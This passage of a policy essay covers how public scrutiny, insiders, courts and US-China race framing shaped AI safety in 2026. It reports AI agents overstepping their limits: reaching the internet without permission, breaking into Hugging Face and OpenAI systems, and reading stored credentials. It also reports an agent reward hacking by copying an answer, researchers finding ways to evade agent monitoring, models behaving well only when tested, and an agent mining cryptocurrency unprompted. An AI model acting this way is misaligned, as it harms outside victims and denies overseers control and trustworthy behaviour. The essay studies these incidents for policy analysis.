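| Late May | OpenAI staff saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | August |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff decided that the test could continue | August |
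| 5 July | An outage on the message board set off a security incident | August |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| 19 July | Agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and went on to gain administrator access to part of its cloud | August |

The public heard about the break-in quickly because it had an outside victim. Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility (Fortune, 2026). The failures that affected only OpenAI stayed private for longer, from a few weeks to more than two months. If the agents had never left the company's network, outsiders might not know about any of these failures.

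OpenAI came under pressure to explain itself. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies demanded details, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions. The company promised a technical report on 24 July and published it on 26 August, 46 days after the attack, whereas the presidential commission on Three Mile Island took seven months.

OpenAI also paused model testing for two weeks, put some of its largest planned training runs on hold and invested in more AI systems to monitor agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It delayed its next flagship, Astra. In its technical report, OpenAI promised tighter network controls for research, monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training and a more centralised response to incidents.

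The changes to training matter because OpenAI's training had encouraged some of the behaviour. Sabin describes an agent that had to recreate a program, exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success. By December, OpenAI's newest model cheated less than any other in Gray Swan's tests, so the changes may have helped.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to scrutiny. The agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring, so the company had good reason to fix the problem even if nobody outside had noticed. But staff had seen warning signs in May and June and let the test run. The pause came only after the incident had become both more serious and public, and publicity probably made the pause longer and the account of it fuller.

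Within weeks of the disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, paused some evaluations while it added safeguards. OpenAI now keeps a public log, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, of harm that its models have done to others.

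Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a Chinese open-weight model helped Hugging Face respond to the attack by American models.

### Who investigated

The commission on Three Mile Island was independent of the plant's owner, whereas OpenAI chose its own investigators and decided what they could examine. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems.

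Jackson and Ford report that the three had to go through well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. The three relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although Sol was one of the models that had taken part. They could not use the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover that model.

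Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes that under the agreement with OpenAI, the outside investigation did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or how the company planned to prevent another one. Almost all the data covered 7 to 13 July, although agents had used message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after that period. An outside investigation can do little to correct safeguards if it doesn't examine why they failed.

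Still, the investigators told the public things OpenAI had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, while METR's report quotes it directly. METR took no payment, and beSpacific (2026) reproduces METR's statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

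METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. It had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Insiders

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His announcement had 172 million views by 17 September (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

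Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him within an hour and a half. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he admitted the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A senior employee of a Chinese company would probably lose his job for posting this, though there seems to be no case of anyone trying.

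According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that competition would force it to. He also said his colleagues had what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

Four days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and several rival executives agreed. Most of his plan depended on other companies or governments. Anthropic promised to carry out one part alone, which was to bring in outside evaluators. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists this step first.

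Coxon's resignation may have hastened the change in mood, but it was probably not the main cause. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin puts the Hugging Face attack first among the reasons for the change, and Amodei may well have begun his 3,800-word essay before Coxon resigned. Mok suspects that the executives' statements also served commercial and political ends.

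Speaking out can cost employees money. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat within days of a press report and later published its whistleblowing policy. In mid-2025, it was still the only leading developer to have published its policy in full, according to the Future of Life Institute.

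California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A researcher like Coxon, who worked on training models, might not qualify.

### Evaluators inside the companies

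Anthropic kept its promise within five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic argues that publishing some safety evidence could help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see it and publish their conclusions. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove sensitive details.

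METR soon showed why this access is useful. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was technically consistent with this, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

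*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November, also shows the limits of this scrutiny. Most of the METR staff who worked on it thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The arrangement also doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down if METR's conclusion is alarming.

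Outside testing seems to have had a more direct effect at OpenAI. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of tests by two researchers, who found several ways for an agent to avoid the company's monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training in which agents can learn to cheat. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The Hugging Face attack had already given OpenAI a reason to do this, but the researchers identified specific gaps in its monitoring.

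In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge is not legally binding, so it has the same weakness as Britain's voluntary testing.

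### Courts and elections

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack in late August, and Sabin reports that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would never show a visiting researcher, but such investigations often take years.

Most of the court cases concern harm to users. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October; Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry.

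Lawsuits like these have changed products. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls about a month later. Character.AI, which faced several similar lawsuits, stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. This is good evidence for Rice's argument, although Chinese regulators also banned virtual partners for minors. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because people usually can't sue until someone has been harmed.

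Elections are also biased towards visible harms. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, those that favoured safety did well, and strong legislation became much more likely.

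The new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump would still have to sign any bill. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law that month, most of its provisions would take effect in mid-2028, two years after the attack on Hugging Face.

### What outsiders would hear about China

Chinese developers sometimes disclose failures. At the end of 2025, researchers at Alibaba reported that an agent they were training had, without being told to, opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. A firewall flagged the activity. The researchers included this in a technical paper mainly about how they had built the agent, though no law required them to.

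Insiders occasionally speak up too. In July 2025, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models accused the team of copying a competitor's model. Huawei denied it. The accusation was about research honesty rather than safety, and the writer's anonymity suggests that speaking openly might have been risky.

Foreigners can also expose Chinese companies' mistakes. In January 2025, the American security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read a DeepSeek database containing users' chats, and DeepSeek quickly closed it. DeepSeek was much slower to respond to public jailbreaks, one of which still worked on a later model.

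Experts can also influence AI safety in China by advising the state. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI. At the same meeting, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Such advice probably helped to put the risk of losing control of AI into official guidance. It could work faster than an American election if the leadership agreed, but outsiders cannot see what advice the leadership rejects.

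None of this shows how often Chinese agents escape from tests. The number of publicly known escapes could be low because Chinese models are less capable or because companies do not look for escapes. Companies must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, and may tell nobody else. Outsiders cannot distinguish a country with no incidents from one that conceals them. They had a similar problem with America in early July 2026, when OpenAI's staff already knew about the message board but the public did not.

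Hugging Face could then publish its account without asking a government's permission, journalists could press OpenAI for answers, and METR could publish its findings in English, Spanish and Chinese. A Chinese victim might also have been able to publish its account, but it could not have relied on the authorities to allow it. Rice is therefore probably right about exposure.

### Failures that nobody can correct

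Rice's argument assumes that a society survives its mistakes and learns from them. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out what its agents had done. That was soon enough because the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, but it might not be if agents were copying themselves onto computers around the world. In his September essay, Amodei warned that rogue agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. If he is even roughly right, Congress and the courts will be too slow to stop such agents.

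Scrutiny can still help prevent an irreversible disaster if smaller failures of the same kind come first and outsiders learn about them. The attack on Hugging Face was such a failure, and developers strengthened their monitoring within a few months. Later failures may not give warning. Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, as Coxon told Axios, so a dangerous model might behave well until it had a real opportunity to do harm.

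Democracies are worst at exposing the earliest warnings, because these occur inside companies and have no outside victim. OpenAI's staff first saw the message board about six weeks before the attack. A rule requiring the company to report such discoveries to an investigator with the power to stop the test might have prevented the attack, but it would be heavier regulation than Rice wants.

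## What race framing has done to caution

Developers and officials often object that stricter rules would slow American companies but not China. Most advocates of a democratic lead also want strict rules at home. But if describing AI development as a race persuades companies and governments to drop precautions, campaigning for a lead may undermine the caution that is meant to justify that lead.

### Promises to pause

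The reviewers of the AI Safety Index say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made pause commitments between 2023 and 2025 and have since weakened or dropped them. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

In September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It made an exception for an extreme emergency in which "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, the company might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the risk.

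In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if others continued. It now commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

This comes close to making the margin claim company policy, since Anthropic promises to be patient only when it is ahead. But the leading companies overtake each other every few months, so each can often reasonably say that another is ahead, and then none of them has to pause.

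OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. In April 2025 the company added that if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed pausing development as a possible response if safeguards were not ready in time. Since February 2025, it has said that following its own framework may depend on whether other organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing any model whose catastrophic risk it could not reduce, but the index's reviewers say it has since retreated too.

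The companies' reasoning makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, a second company protects few people by withholding its own. The reasoning makes much less sense for loss of control, because a badly aligned model is no safer when a competitor has one too, and each additional one is another chance for a model to escape human control.

### American rivals or Chinese ones

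The companies' wording and timing suggest that they were thinking about American competitors at least as much as Chinese ones. OpenAI referred to any frontier developer and Google to the whole field, which includes xAI as well as DeepSeek. Anthropic widened its exception three months before DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Washington in January 2025, and when it dropped its promise in 2026, its closest competitors were OpenAI and Google.

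American companies would have reason to hurry because of their domestic rivals even if no Chinese developer were close to the frontier. If only one American company had a frontier model, it would be a few months ahead of China and could wait several weeks without losing its lead. Rivalry among American companies is therefore probably the main reason that pause commitments failed.

Money adds to the pressure. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its own until at least the following year. Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom".

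China still matters, but mostly indirectly. In explaining its February change, Anthropic complained that governments had acted slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness. A law binding every American developer would have removed the strongest domestic reason for dropping the promise, but opponents of such laws kept bringing up China. Arbel and Tokson (2026) suggest in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that an arms race can put real pressure on developers or simply give those that neglect safety "a convenient alibi". Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer is responding to pressure or making an excuse.

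### China as an argument against regulation

American technology companies were using this argument well before ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, would "let China take the lead on AI".

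The largest campaign came in 2025, for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed as part of a budget bill. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of an industry group who called the ban "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said a patchwork of state laws would slow the country down. Advertisements for the ban warned against letting China gain an advantage.

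The campaign failed. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is not clear evidence that the argument worked, because his main stated objection was that the bill judged models by size instead of by how people used them. The argument may have had more effect on Congress, which still had not passed a frontier safety law by December 2026. But Congress has failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so it might have done little about AI even without a Chinese competitor.

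The executive branch has been more receptive. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and begins by stating that the United States is racing for global dominance. It directs agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding certain funds. Despite this framing, the plan also calls for safety measures, including research into how models work and how to control them, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures delay American developers very little.

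Some officials have gone further and said that speed should come before safety. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused to work on safety, it might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. When Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI more widely, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was writing about military AI, but he was a senior official in a democracy recommending the trade of safety for speed that critics of racing fear.

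President Trump took a similar line in September 2026, when Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote his replies: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". Leavy thought Trump's instinct was right. But the second reply fits poorly with the margin claim, because Trump said America was leading and gave no sign that he wanted to use any of the lead for safety.

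His government's later actions were more cautious than his posts. Within two weeks it had agreed to talks with China on AI risk, and by December it had drawn up a voluntary safety accord and was pressing companies to hire outside auditors. Race framing seems to have made binding federal rules harder to pass without preventing informal ones.

### The Regulation Sacrifice

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is the fullest criticism of this way of thinking. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls it the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that countries should remove safety rules because every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. Abiri accepts the aim of national security and examines whether deregulation achieves it, leaving aside whether the race is real. Deregulation would achieve that aim only if three assumptions held.

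One claim is that faster development produces a lasting lead. Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

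This is good evidence about models, but leads can last much longer in hardware. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few companies have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, where success depends on factories and on skills that nobody can download. So a government that wanted a lasting lead would do better to protect its advantage in chips than to deregulate its AI developers. That is roughly what Amodei recommends.

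The Regulation Sacrifice also assumes that rules slow innovation substantially. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The argument is persuasive for rules that require companies to test models and disclose the results, since these cost little compared with training. It is less persuasive for the rules now under discussion, such as a compulsory wait between one model and the next, which is meant to slow development.

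Abiri disputes the remaining assumption, that a faster, less regulated industry makes the United States safer overall. In the near term, deregulation leaves the country more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda. Later, it spreads the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, which only a few state laboratories once had. In the long term, it encourages companies to deploy very powerful systems that nobody can control. A lead over China does not protect Americans from any of these harms if the system causing them is American.

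Abiri's case works well against officials who want to deregulate, but less well against Amodei, who wants both binding rules and a lead. If competitors catch up within months whatever the leader does, deregulating to gain a lead makes little sense. But the leader would also have only those months to work on safety, which weakens Amodei's claim that a lead provides a margin for it.

### Who promotes the race story

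Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has written two papers on where the story of a race to superintelligence comes from. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The later paper, written with three co-authors, describes how companies used the story to ask for military contracts, export controls, lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres. One of its authors based the article in Transformer on it.

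OpenAI has probably used the race framing the longest. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 comments on the government's Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every policy request to competition with China, including looser copyright rules for training data.

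Policymakers have also used the same story to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China, hoping to prevent Beijing from reaching AGI first. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that America would win if the world, China included, ran on American technology. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed with Sacks, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, supported the restrictions. The race story therefore gives little guidance on policy, and companies can usually find a version that suits them.

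A self-interested claim can still be true. Nuclear scientists had careers to gain from the Manhattan Project, and Germany did have a bomb programme. Transformer has connections too, and discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and funded some of the research organisations that shaped Biden's policy. The research shows that officials heard about the race mostly from people who stood to gain from it, which is a good reason to check the story against what China is doing.

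### Does the framing change public opinion?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in a June 2018 survey experiment on 2,000 American adults, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned people to four groups. One read a short nationalist message, one read a short message about the risks of an arms race, one read a short message about common humanity, and one read no message. Everyone then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. They also said how far they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

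The nationalist message made little difference to either answer. Only the warning about an arms race had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment by about a quarter. People who favoured one of the two policies were hardly less likely to favour the other.

The experiment is old, and its questions were about weapons and cooperation, not safety rules for companies. Short messages in a survey are also much weaker than years of speeches and advertising. But more recent polling suggests that the public has not accepted the argument against regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. If race framing has weakened caution in the United States, it has probably done so by persuading officials and executives rather than voters.

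### When leaders held back

The best evidence for the margin claim is that leading developers have sometimes waited. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to around fifty organisations that build or protect important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Two months later, it released a successor with stronger safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

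Anthropic seems to have been well ahead in this skill at the time, and it used some of that lead for safety. The restriction may not have been much of a sacrifice, because many of the organisations were large potential customers and a limited release also saved computing power. But a company that feared a rival's launch the following week would have found it harder to wait.

In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which also had strong cyber skills, in stages and with new protections. Z.ai was months behind the American leaders, and its government had not required a staged release. If developers were careful because they had a lead, Z.ai would probably have hurried. Z.ai and Anthropic may instead both have been reacting to what their models could do. Anthropic's release was safer because Anthropic kept control of its model, whereas staging the release of an open-weight model like GLM-5.3 only delays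 the developer's loss of control.

The September call for a slowdown was more ambitious. Amodei said it was needed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents might behave. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so, but he did not propose a halt. Other executives, including Altman and Musk, agreed that development should slow down.

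Amodei's plan would, in effect, let American companies slow down as long as China could not catch up. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI", and he asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Anthropic took its next steps alone on 30 November. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company moved the start of the model's main training from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build better ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

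OpenAI and Google had not stopped, so the delay used up Anthropic's lead over them and hardly touched America's lead over China.

The 14-day wait also gives a rough idea of how much domestic competition matters. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is willing to wait alone for only a sixth to a quarter of the time it thinks everyone should wait. China could catch up just as freely during a compulsory wait as during a voluntary one, so most of the difference presumably comes from competition with companies that an American law would bind.

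Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8 per cent in early trading. One day's trading proves little, but it might give some encouragement to executives who say the market forces them to hurry.

Developers seem to have held back in 2026 mainly because of an alarming accident and faster progress. If the size of the lead over China were the main reason for their caution, they should have become less careful as the lead shrank, as it seems to have done between spring and summer. Their boldest acts of restraint came later, in September and November. A lead may still have made restraint easier, because no American executive offered to slow down past the point where China would catch up.

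Some critics think this condition makes the plan inadequate. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China were determined to race, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he says, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

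### Is China racing?

Whether America could safely slow AI development by more than its lead depends partly on China's goals. If China were trying to build superintelligence first, it would use the time to overtake, but it might not if it mainly wanted to make its factories more productive.

Much of China's official policy fits the second description. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Chinese policymakers have long asked what AI can do for the Party's goals over the next five years. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the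 country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argues that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. He attributes this to Beijing's priorities and the limits on what the industry can buy. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of building AGI. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing.

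There is also a reasonable case that China is competing for the lead in AI. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. Officials have reportedly restricted foreign travel by some leading AI researchers, which suggests they see AI as strategic. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi Jinping's government evidently wants influence over how the world uses AI, even if it isn't trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

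Low spending is also ambiguous evidence about China's intentions, because Chinese companies cannot buy enough advanced chips to spend much more. A country desperate to win but short of chips would probably concentrate on efficiency and applications too. If so, export controls may partly explain why China does not appear to be racing, and lifting them could change its behaviour. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but worry that it might feel forced to if Americans keep insisting that the race has begun.

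China's motives matter less to the margin claim than this debate implies. In 2026, Chinese companies published models only months behind the best American ones for ordinary commercial reasons. An American slowdown would let them close the gap whether or not Beijing had a plan for superintelligence. Motives would matter more after they caught up. A country that was only following might then slow down too, particularly if it had been copying the leader, whereas one that was racing would carry on.

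There is some evidence that American talk of a race makes caution harder to defend in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 when Washington published its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's opening line on global dominance, saying it made life very difficult for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but the complaint is plausible, since American officials also cite Chinese ambitions to argue against guardrails.

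Beijing also responded badly to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry described his essay as more proof that America was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", although it was a chief executive's blog post and not White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, correctly said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while restricting its chips, computing power and models. Chinese officials have their own reasons to attack export controls, so the reaction does not prove that they would have welcomed a plan without them.

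### Talks with Beijing

The two governments nevertheless moved towards official talks in 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, they announced new channels for consultation, though specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the channels' promise uncertain. By July, officials were planning talks on AI for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Scott Bessent was to lead the American side, although he had said that nothing else would matter if China won. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

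Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the exchanges a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while Xinhua referred simply to AI. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that the technology must develop under human control.

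An incident channel could be useful. If an American AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither government promised to test models, slow development or let the other inspect anything. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release, perhaps through an international standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. The September agreement does less than even the easiest of these.

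The short history of talks between the United States and China on AI safety does not fit very well with Anthropic's argument, made in May, that such talks go best when the American lead is large. By the measure Abiri cites, that lead was several times larger in early 2024 than a year later. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed on nothing concrete, although Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The regular dialogue and the incident channel came in 2026, when the American lead was a few months.

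The United States also had a new president, models had become far more capable, and the attack on Hugging Face had made the danger easier to imagine. A handful of meetings is too little evidence to separate these causes. But a smaller lead may have helped in a way that Anthropic's argument leaves out. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing its advantage. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the logic is sound. An agreement requires both governments to be willing, and a large lead may make Beijing keener to talk but gives Washington less reason to offer anything.

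Amodei compares his speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles, ABC News reports, and nuclear arms control has a longer record. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1963 the two countries banned most nuclear tests, although the United States had far more long-range missiles. The next year the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to freeze missile numbers, which would have kept the Soviets behind. It accepted a limit in 1972, after overtaking the United States in land-based long-range missiles.

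Judging by this record, a large lead did not prevent an agreement about a danger both sides shared, such as radioactive fallout, but the weaker side would not accept a cap until it had caught up. If AI follows the same pattern, America could keep its lead and still get a channel for communicating about incidents or a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. A limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder to negotiate while America was far ahead.
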